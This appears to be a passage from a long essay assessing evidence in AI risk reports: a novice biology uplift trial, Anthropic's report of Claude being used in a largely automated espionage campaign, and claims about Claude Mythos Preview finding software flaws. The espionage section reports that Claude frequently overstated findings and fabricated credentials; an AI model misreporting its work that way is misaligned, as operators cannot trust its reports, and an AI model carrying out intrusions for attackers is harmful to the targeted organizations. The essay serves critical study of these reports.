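> Four of 77 novices with AI models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of 76 who had only the internet. The trial was too small to show whether the models helped. Access to models could plausibly have lowered the completion rate by as much as 10 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7. A later analysis suggests that models make success on a single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. We tested models available between June and August 2025 and have not run this trial on newer ones.

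The trial team came close to this standard. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, explained that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. The team was less careful with a supporting figure. The summary says the group with models did better at 16 of 17 steps, but the paper reports 21 of 22. The paper's abstract also concludes that models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, which is too firm because the data are consistent with models doubling the completion rate.

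### Why the result does not settle the matter for 2026 models

Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They got GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. In a post for the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's senior researchers called the result a "mid-2025 snapshot" and said that four frontier models had launched during the trial.

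Whether newer models would help more depends on what held participants back in the trial. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, errors that a better model might avoid. Of the participants who had access to the models, 40% never uploaded an image for help, so some may have used the models poorly. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and a more knowledgeable chatbot might not help much with that.

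Models already help novices a great deal with biology problems that can be solved on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on such problems as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Citing this study alone makes models look more useful to amateurs than the laboratory evidence shows, but citing only the laboratory trial leaves out the clearest effect measured so far.

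Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because others can build specialized tools on top of a model. A lab releasing a model in late 2026 can cite the trial, with its date, as background but cannot present it as a test of the new model. The lab may still give that model a precautionary rating, treating it as dangerous because tests could not rule out the danger.

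The METR post proposes repeating the trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each new model in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so no lab could fit one into the weeks between training a model and releasing it. The proposal also depends on the lab being able to tighten its safeguards if a later trial has worrying results, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

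Repeat trials would be useful even if they were inconclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers. The forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

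### What to publish and what to hold back

In biology, the details that let readers check a result may also help someone do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a study by who should see them. The public tier includes the research question, type of participant, general method, main findings and limitations, including statistical power. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also get the full threat model (an account of who might do what), in-depth methods and detailed interpretation. A model's specific weaknesses, its training data and private test sets would stay with the developer and others directly responsible for safety. The developer could share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

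Many of these placements depend on the result. If a test shows that a model is exploitable, the Frontier Model Forum advises against naming the model. This limits attention hazard but can skew the public record, because labs would publish reassuring results in more detail than alarming ones. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness whenever a lab claims that its model *cannot* do something, which would partly address the problem. Such a claim gives attackers little useful information and encourages people to relax, so outsiders should be able to check it.

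In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present STREAM, a reporting standard they drew up after consulting 23 experts. It is a checklist of 28 criteria for what a model report should contain, in six groups: the threat, the test's construction, how testers drew out the model's abilities, its performance, the human comparison and the interpretation. The first version applies to chemical and biological benchmarks (sets of questions put to a model) and has only preliminary guidance for trials with people. The criteria cover how a test is reported, not how good it is, so a lab could score well with a clear account of a poor experiment.

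| Detail | Reporting tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Public, unless the result exposes a vulnerable model | Exact version, and which safeguards were active |
| Example task | Public if harmless | One example with a response |
| Ways of drawing out the model's abilities | Trusted networks, though a broad outline may be public | A sufficiently detailed description |
| Uncertainty | Statistical power and other limitations are public | Measures of uncertainty and the number of test runs |
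| Interpretation | Main finding public, detailed analysis for trusted networks | Conclusions tied to the evidence, with the results that would have overturned them |

Informing readers and preventing misuse conflict most over how much to disclose about the way testers drew out the model's abilities. A weak result may mean that the model is weak or that the testers prompted it badly, and readers cannot tell which without a description of the method. The same description might help someone misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the lab leave the sensitive parts out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This is better than asking the public to trust an undisclosed network, provided that the independent body is free to state its disagreements.

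Hong and colleagues published far more than the public tier would require, including detailed methods and their analysis code. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had one seat on the advisory board that approved publication after weighing the risks. Using harmless stand-in materials made it easier to publish this much detail, and a lab that plans to publish can design its trial the same way.

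For small effects, the most valuable item in STREAM is the requirement to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so no score in its study could have shown whether the model was dangerous. If a lab sets a limit beforehand, such as a doubling of the completion rate, it can report whether the uncertainty interval is entirely below the limit, entirely above it, or includes it. The interval in the 2025 trial would have included that limit, so the correct report would have been that the trial was inconclusive.

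## Anthropic's 2025 report on AI-run espionage

Hong and colleagues could estimate how much models helped novices because half of their participants had no model. A lab that catches real attackers has no such comparison group. It has a log of what the attackers asked its model to do and must infer the rest.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published on 13 November, describes an operation by a group Anthropic named GTG-1002. According to the report, Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its extent, while banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organizations and contacting the authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed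 a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

In a shorter public post with the same title, Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said it believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

### The 80 to 90% figure

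Anthropic has described this figure in several ways. Two of the descriptions come from the December 2025 congressional testimony of Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

| Where | 80 to 90% of what |
|---|---|
| Full report, summary | "tactical operations" |
| Full report, main text | "all tactical work", with people supplying 10 to 20% of "total effort" |
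| Public post | "the campaign" |
| Graham, spoken testimony | "the work that previously required humans to do" |
| Graham, written testimony | "campaign tasks" |

These are different quantities. Tactical work leaves out choosing the targets and building the attack system, while "the campaign" seems to include both. A share of tasks depends on how finely someone divides the work, and a share of effort depends on how someone weighs an hour of a model's running time against an hour of a person's work.

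Anthropic wrote that it based the figure on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but it did not publish the calculation. Two worked examples in the full report show how much the choice of unit matters. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spends five to 20 minutes. Claude's share could be any of these:

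1. By time, it is about 95 to 97%, comparing the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other.
2. By listed steps, it is 14 of 16 in the first example and 9 of 11 in the second, or 88% and 82%.
3. By listed approvals, it is zero, because a person gave all of them.

Counting steps gives results inside Anthropic's range, but Anthropic has not said that it counted this way.

None of these methods counts work that the attackers did elsewhere. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the hardest part was building the framework that directed Claude, and that people had done it. If the logs showed 90 hours of work by Claude and 10 by people, Claude's share would be 90%. If people had also spent 80 hours building the framework, Claude's share of the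 whole project would be 50%.

The figure is compatible with humans controlling the important decisions. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In the public post, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The full report describes a campaign as starting when an operator enters a target, so the estimate is probably per target, not a total for all 30.

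Some of these decisions took little effort. The newsletter article *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* cites *The Wall Street Journal* for commands as short as "yes, continue", but also for one that asked Claude whether it was sure. A person can decide in seconds whether a break-in goes ahead, so the phrase "without substantial human intervention" is too strong unless "substantial" refers only to time. Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

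Claude's errors are a bigger problem for the figure. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The attackers had to check every result. The percentage may include tasks that Claude got wrong, so it measures activity, not success. If the attackers checked results outside Claude, Anthropic had no way to time that work. The public post was milder. It said that Claude "didn't always work perfectly" and left out "frequently", a word Graham used again in his written testimony.

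Klein and Graham also estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people. This roughly agrees with the estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the labour, which would let one person do the work of five to ten. The ten-person estimate is more useful to readers because it compares the operation with one run without Claude, but Graham called it preliminary and did not describe a measurement behind it. Anthropic could have written that Claude carried out most of the technical steps it could see, that people approved each major escalation, and that it could not measure what the attackers did elsewhere.

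### The corrected speed

Anthropic first wrote in its public post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. On 14 November, the day after publication, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The full report gives the lower rate. Anthropic dated the correction and quoted both wordings at the foot of the post.

The difference is large. At 1,000 requests a second, two weeks of continuous operation would produce about 1.2 billion requests. Several requests a second is still faster than anyone can type, but it is ordinary for a computer program. Anthropic argued in the full report that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". The tempo does show that nobody typed each request by hand, but not how much Claude decided and how much the attackers had written into their framework beforehand.

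By then the wrong number had reached specialists. Mike Bell, the founder of a security company, wrote SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* within 24 hours of the announcement. He called the rate noteworthy and suggested that the attackers must have faced substantial costs. More than a month after the correction, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that attacks now move too fast for defenders who rely on sharing information with one another. His evidence still included two weeks of activity at the original figure of thousands of requests per second.

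Other details changed in retelling. Lee placed the 30 targets in the United States, although Graham's written testimony referred to foreign governments and global companies. CyberScoop opened its article by saying that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, when Anthropic had claimed roughly 30 attempts. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* gave the number of successful intrusions as four, but Anthropic's report and post give no exact number. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which was more careful than Anthropic's own title.

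Anthropic had publicly overstated a security claim before. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then its chief information security officer, claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. Those readers are the least able to spot such an error, so a lab has more reason to check the popular version of a report than the technical one.

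### Missing indicators of compromise

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, as quoted by CyberScoop. An offensive-security specialist who uses the name djnn wrote that the paper "smells like bullshit". The Stack reproduced djnn's list of what a threat report normally contains: domain names and file hashes linked to the attack, the origin and dates of any phishing emails, the attackers' tools, recommendations, and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

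A good way to judge a misuse report is to check whether it includes indicators, such as an attacker's network address, because readers can act on them. A hospital's security team can search its old logs for the address and often find out the same day whether it appears. If the team knows only that attackers used Claude to scan networks, it has nothing specific to search for, since a scan may look the same whether a person, a script or a model started it.

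Anthropic did have indicators. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said. Graham testified that the recipients included other frontier labs. Nobody else can check what Anthropic sent, and Beaumont's complaint still holds for every defender who did not receive the indicators.

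A lab can have good reasons to withhold indicators. A published address may reveal how the lab detected the attackers or help someone identify the victims. By November, two months after detecting the attackers, Anthropic had already banned the accounts, and those reasons had weakened. It could have published the addresses that no longer revealed anything sensitive and explained why it was withholding the rest.

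Indicators also go out of date, because attackers can change an address in minutes. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, asked for information that would stay useful longer, namely prompts, code samples and examples of failures. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack, but noted that readers still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the output was. Publishing working prompts could help other attackers, but Anthropic could have described more of Claude's failures at little risk.

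### Unnamed tools and victims

Anthropic listed types of tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, without naming any product. It said most were standard open-source software. Defenders could have used the names to decide which existing detections to check first, and attackers would have learned little from them.

Withholding the victims' names is easier to defend. The victims may still be investigating, and publicity can expose them to further attacks. Anthropic said it notified affected organizations privately, which is a lab's first duty to them. But without the names, readers have no one outside Anthropic to ask about the attacks. Bell listed evidence that would have strengthened the claims, including statements from victims, confirmation from a government agency and analysis by independent researchers. The House committee's hearing is weak corroboration because the committee's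 invitation cited Anthropic's own report.

### The attribution to China

In November Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but it did not publish its evidence. Klein then told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He added that the operators mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he could not reveal. In December Graham gave the House committee much the same account and pointed to the network the group had used to disguise its access to Claude.

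Anthropic has now given a basis for the attribution, although readers had to wait for it and still cannot check the strongest part. The attackers' office hours are weak evidence because an impostor, or anyone else in the same time zone, could keep them. Overlapping infrastructure is better evidence, but outsiders would need the addresses to confirm it. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

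Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose owner was likely to notice. She suggested that the attackers wanted attention. This is speculation, but it shows why Anthropic should have explained from the start its "high confidence" that the group was Chinese state-sponsored.

Attribution may also be getting harder in general. Investigators often identify a group by its usual tools and techniques. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tested whether AI agents imitating five known groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group, left distinguishable traces in their attacks. The paper warns that identifying attackers this way may fail as AI-run operations spread. GTG-1002 mostly used tools that anyone can download, so its choice of tools could not have identified it with much certainty.

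### Familiar techniques and few successes

Beaumont also said that the attackers were not "inventing something new here", according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), which reported that many researchers compared AI with Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that people have used for decades. Anthropic agrees on this point. Graham testified that the campaign had applied existing methods at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. The disagreement is over whether it matters that attackers can use familiar methods with much less labour.

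Critics replied that the AI's work had achieved little. The attackers breached only a handful of about 30 targets, a success rate Bell put at roughly 10 to 17%. Ars Technica asked whether they would have succeeded more often with traditional methods. Nobody has published a comparison that could answer this.

Claude may still have been useful to the attackers despite the low success rate. If one operator with Claude did the work of ten people, one operator alone could have attempted about three targets in the same time. Even if all three attempts had succeeded, that may be fewer than the handful of intrusions achieved with Claude. This argument depends on Anthropic's unverified estimate of labour saved, so that estimate deserved more explanation than the 80 to 90% figure that made the headlines.

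### The regulatory-capture accusation

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it. Anthropic's critics use the term for a company that spreads fear to win rules that burden its competitors.

After the report appeared, US senator Chris Murphy wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* explains his view that companies like Anthropic use questionable studies to push for rules that would disadvantage open models, whose weights anyone can download. LeCun also had an interest in such rules, because Meta had released open models.

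A month before Anthropic published its espionage report, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Commentators have discussed the accusation alongside the report, but Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about his fears over AI, as Dave Lee (2025) reported on 15 October in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the charge.

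Anthropic's policy requests give some evidence about its motives. In the report it called for better safeguards, detection and sharing of threat information, but did not ask for limits on open models. In December Graham asked Congress for government testing of models, stronger channels for sharing indicators of misuse, and more help for defenders. He also used the occasion to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. So Anthropic did use the case to promote policies it wanted, but not the ones LeCun described. This does not show whether its account of the attack is accurate, since a company with something to gain can still report a real attack accurately. But its interest is a good reason to want evidence that others can check.

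The research and advisory firm Forrester thought the critics had gone too far. Its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* warns that security teams who dismiss such reports as hype develop blind spots, because only the companies that run the models can see this kind of misuse. It also concedes that the disclosures are marketing. The warning is fair, since a report can be useful before anyone has confirmed every claim in it. But the uses it suggests are briefing boards, planning controls and running test attacks, which prepare a company for a future attack. They would not help it find out whether GTG-1002 had already broken in.

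Anthropic also wrote that, although it could see only how people used Claude, the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". It gave no evidence from other models. The statement would have been reasonable as a warning to other labs to check their own logs.

### What later capability results changed

Some early critics questioned whether models could do what the report described. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can". The article described automating complex chains of tasks with so little human involvement as "elusive".

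It is now hard to dismiss Anthropic's account on the ground that no model could have done the work. The Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill* cites a 2025 experiment in which language models outperformed many human professionals at real-world hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's network-attack tests in 2026 also count against Tentler's view.

Later tests make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm it. Most involve newer models, and none can show what happened on 30 particular networks in September 2025. They also don't give defenders the indicators of compromise they lacked, or give readers a way to check the attribution.

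### Misuse reports by Volexity and OpenAI

The Stack compared Anthropic's report with two earlier reports by other companies on suspected Chinese groups that used AI. On 8 October 2025 the security firm Volexity published the techniques and indicators of compromise of a group it called UTA0388. Volexity said with "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models. It acknowledged that no single piece of evidence could prove this, and based its judgment on the group's nonsensical decisions and the tempo and variety of its campaigns.

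A security firm like Volexity can collect traces of an intrusion but usually has to infer that a model was involved, while a lab like Anthropic knows that attackers used its model but often has to infer what happened to the victims. Each can supply evidence the other lacks, which is another reason for labs to share indicators with more than a small group. Volexity also stated its confidence and its reasons together, whereas Anthropic's reasons came out later, in an interview and testimony.

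OpenAI, which was in the same position as Anthropic, mapped attackers' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK in its October 2025 report. This suggests that a lab can produce such a mapping from its own records. OpenAI also described some of what the attackers had made as basic prototypes "consistent with low-to-mid maturity malware", so readers could tell that the software was real but not very advanced.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

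Anthropic's next large threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), answered much of the criticism about evidence. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The section on cyber operations lists indicators for several groups, including the network addresses they attacked from, the places where they sent stolen data, and the domains they controlled. Anthropic also names malware, open-source tools and some of the attackers' online aliases.

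The case of GTG-20006, a group Anthropic links to Russian espionage, shows the improvement. Anthropic names five pieces of malware for Windows, one for Android and one for iPhones. It says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group, and cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders can compare these claims with evidence from other sources. By contrast, Anthropic now describes the 2025 campaign as "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds weaker than "high confidence". This may only be house style, since Anthropic applies "suspected" to other groups in the same report.

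Anthropic is also more precise about autonomy. It places the cases on a range instead of giving one percentage for all of them. At one end, attackers used Claude as an engineering assistant; at the other, systems attacked several victims for hours or days with little supervision. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Readers can tell what the agents did because Anthropic gives the task, a count and a duration. Anthropic adds that people still chose targets and reviewed results. It also says that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, whereas readers of the 2025 report could easily have assumed that more autonomy meant more harm.

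The report includes advice for organizations that none of these groups attacked. Criminals stole the keys that customers use to reach AI models, then ran attacks at the customers' expense and under their names. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic tells companies to protect these keys as carefully as any other production credential and to buy access only through authorized channels.

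The evidence on uplift is still limited. Anthropic says it tries to measure how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but its cyber cases mostly rest on its own judgement of how many skilled people the work would once have required. It does better with influence operations, the covert campaigns to shape public opinion, which it rates on an outside measure called the Breakout Scale. It has no comparable scale for hacking. One influence network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, but the articles attracted little visible engagement, and Anthropic put the operation in the second-lowest of six categories.

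The indicators also reached the public late. Some of the activity dates from December 2025, so defenders outside Anthropic's sharing arrangements may have waited as long as nine months for indicators of it. Anthropic lists no indicators for GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for unknown flaws. The group found several flaws in what Anthropic calls a major security product, which the company does not name. Withholding the name is sensible if the flaws remain unfixed, but Anthropic does not say whether the product's maker has fixed them, so the product's customers cannot tell whether they are still exposed.

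## Claude Mythos Preview: announcing bugs that could not yet be shown

Anthropic had a stronger case for withholding details from its announcement of 7 April 2026 than from the espionage report, which critics could fairly fault for leaving out information that would have helped defenders. The announcement concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web ...". Developers had so far fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Describing the rest would have given attackers a way into systems that nobody could yet protect.

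Anthropic wanted to warn the public about the total number of bugs while keeping nearly all of them secret, and coordinated disclosure has no step for that. It needed ways to make the total believable without showing most of the bugs.

### The bugs Anthropic could describe

The best evidence came from flaws that developers had already fixed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explained several of them in enough detail for a specialist to check. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, uses to track which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code did not check where an acknowledged range of data began. An attacker could give a starting point about two billion positions away, causing a calculation to overflow so that the code treated the same number as both below one limit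 and above another. The code then tried to write to an address that did not exist, and the machine crashed.

The same post also reported details that made the results less impressive. The 16-year-old flaw that Mythos found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but they pointed out that no one could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000.

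They also compared Mythos with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times. According to a footnote, the target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox, without the sandbox that normally confines an attack.

The announcement was less careful about the total. A second sentence claimed thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) "in every major operating system and every major web browser", along with other software. A reader could take this to mean thousands in each. According to flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card contains no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate.

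Anthropic withheld the model from the public for fear of misuse, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days.

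### Hash commitments

For some of the secret flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic commitment, which lets someone prove later that they had a document on a certain date without revealing it now. It works like this:

1. Anthropic writes a document that describes a flaw or contains the code to exploit it.
2. It runs the document through SHA-3, a public mathematical function that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash.
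3. It publishes the hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document, or construct a different document with the same hash.
4. After the developer has fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the document. Anyone can run it through SHA-3 and check that the hashes match.

The April post lists 15 hashes of documents covering attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, flaws in cryptography libraries and several other items. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the developer. The list doesn't give the reporting dates, so outsiders could not work out when each document was due.

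Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash reveals nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could even be empty. Until Anthropic releases the file, readers know only that it has committed itself to some file. Once the file is public, they can rule out that Anthropic wrote or improved the evidence after publishing the hash. But fifteen documents that Anthropic chose itself can't show whether thousands of other findings are real.

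Anthropic has since built a much better version, a public ledger that held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that each hash covers a standard document that includes the project, the type of flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so it cannot commit to many doubtful findings and quietly drop the bad ones. But the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so proving that a hash existed on a given date requires a copy of the ledger saved by someone outside the company.

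### What 198 reviewed reports can support

Anthropic relied on a sample to support its claims about the thousands of flaws it could not describe. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand. They gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

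Suppose Anthropic had drawn the 198 reports at random:

1. 89% of 198 is 176 reports with an exact match.
2. Wilson's method, used above for the laboratory trial, gives a 95% range of 84% to 93% for the rate among all the findings.
3. 98% of 198 is 194 reports within one level, which gives a range of 95% to 99%.
4. Out of every 1,000 findings that nobody had reviewed, contractors would probably agree exactly with the model's rating on between 840 and 930.

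Anthropic sent the reviewers the most severe findings rather than a random sample. A random sample of 198 reports would have been large enough, even for a total in the thousands, but a high rate of agreement is easier to reach among severe findings. If 85 of every 100 reviewed flaws were critical, a model that labelled every flaw critical would match the reviewers 85% of the time.

The more important missing figure was the false-alarm rate, the share of reported flaws that are not real. The 89% measures agreement about severity. If the contractors counted a false report as a disagreement, at most 22 of the 198 reports were false. If they rated only reports they had already accepted as real, the 89% does not measure false alarms at all. A second copy of Mythos had also screened the reports before any person saw them, so even a perfect score would not have described the model's unscreened output.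 The sample also could not show how many flaws the model had missed.

Anthropic had stronger evidence for memory errors, which an automatic tool can confirm by detecting when a program misuses memory. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 reports of such errors from Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real, so the true rate of false reports is probably below 3%. This is a good result, but it comes from an older model and does not carry over to flaws that this kind of tool does not detect, such as a faulty login check.

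Six weeks later Anthropic published a much larger sample in its first progress update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). By 22 May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were also of high or critical severity.

The April sample had therefore given too favourable a picture. When a reviewer agrees exactly with a rating of "high", the flaw stays in the top two levels, so if the 198 reports had been typical, at least 84% of the later ones should have stayed there. Only 62% did, or 69% excluding false alarms. In April Anthropic could have written that its model had flagged thousands of possible serious flaws, that people had checked 198 of the most severe, and that it did not yet know what checks of the others would find.

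### Schneier's objections

The security writer Bruce Schneier first responded in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, calling the launch "very much a PR play" and complaining that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points. He and David Lie made a fuller case in an essay for *The Globe and Mail*, reprinted on Schneier on Security as *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They described the decision to let vendors patch first as the sort of responsible disclosure that security researchers had long urged, but objected that the public had almost nothing with which to judge it.

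They wrote that Anthropic had shown "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without giving the false-alarm rate. They noted that when independent researchers tested similar models, the ones that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible bugs in correct code. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, so the rate affects how dangerous the model would be as well as how useful it is to defenders.

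Schneier and Lie also questioned who had received access. Language models work best on material that resembles their training data, which includes popular browsers and open-source projects. They are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise and use the model's reasoning to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. The roughly 50 large organizations with access could not replace the wider research community's knowledge, so Schneier and Lie wanted academics and specialists to have access too.

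Their last objection, a political one, was that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and the people who would suffer from its mistakes had no say. They asked for internationally coordinated rules on independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for researchers outside industry.

The criticism about false alarms was correct in April, and Anthropic partly addressed it in May. But Schneier and Lie's essay was wrong to say that Mythos had turned flaws it found in Firefox into 181 usable attacks. Opus 4.6 had found those flaws, Firefox's developers had already fixed them, and the attacks worked only against the test program. Even careful critics can pass on an inflated version of a claim when the condition that limits it is in a footnote.

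Anthropic has since widened access. In October 2026 it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that smaller security firms, open-source developers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the lowest tier, and that Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest tier together with the US government. The lowest tier is much more restrictive than the middle one, which individual researchers cannot apply for. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attack tasks, five times each, the model completed four of the 50 trials with the lowest tier's safeguards and 34 with the middle tier's. The wider access partly answers the complaint that access was too narrow, but Anthropic still mostly decides whom to admit.

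### Replications with cheaper models

Some critics thought Mythos was not much better than models already available to the public. Schneier and Lie cited the security company Aisle, which had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collected similar reports. The chief executive of Hugging Face described a test in which small open-weight models "recovered much of the same analysis" of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. Stanislav Fort, an AI security specialist, tested eight existing models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as evidence of Mythos's skill, and all eight found it. It is unclear whether these were all separate experiments.

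The results suggest that recognizing these flaws does not require Mythos. They are much less informative about finding flaws, because the replicators already knew from Anthropic's publication which flaws to test, whereas Mythos had to search whole projects without knowing whether they contained any. A fairer comparison would give the cheaper models the same projects and budget, and count real flaws and false reports. It would also include code in which the flaws had been fixed, since a model that calls all code vulnerable will appear to find every known bug.

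The replications also addressed only part of Anthropic's claim. Carlini and colleagues had written that publicly available models were very good at finding vulnerabilities, and had advised defenders to start using those models. They stressed Mythos Preview's improvement in exploiting vulnerabilities, as in the Firefox comparison. To challenge that, a critic would need to show an open-weight model writing working exploits under the same conditions.

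### Independent tests and partners' results

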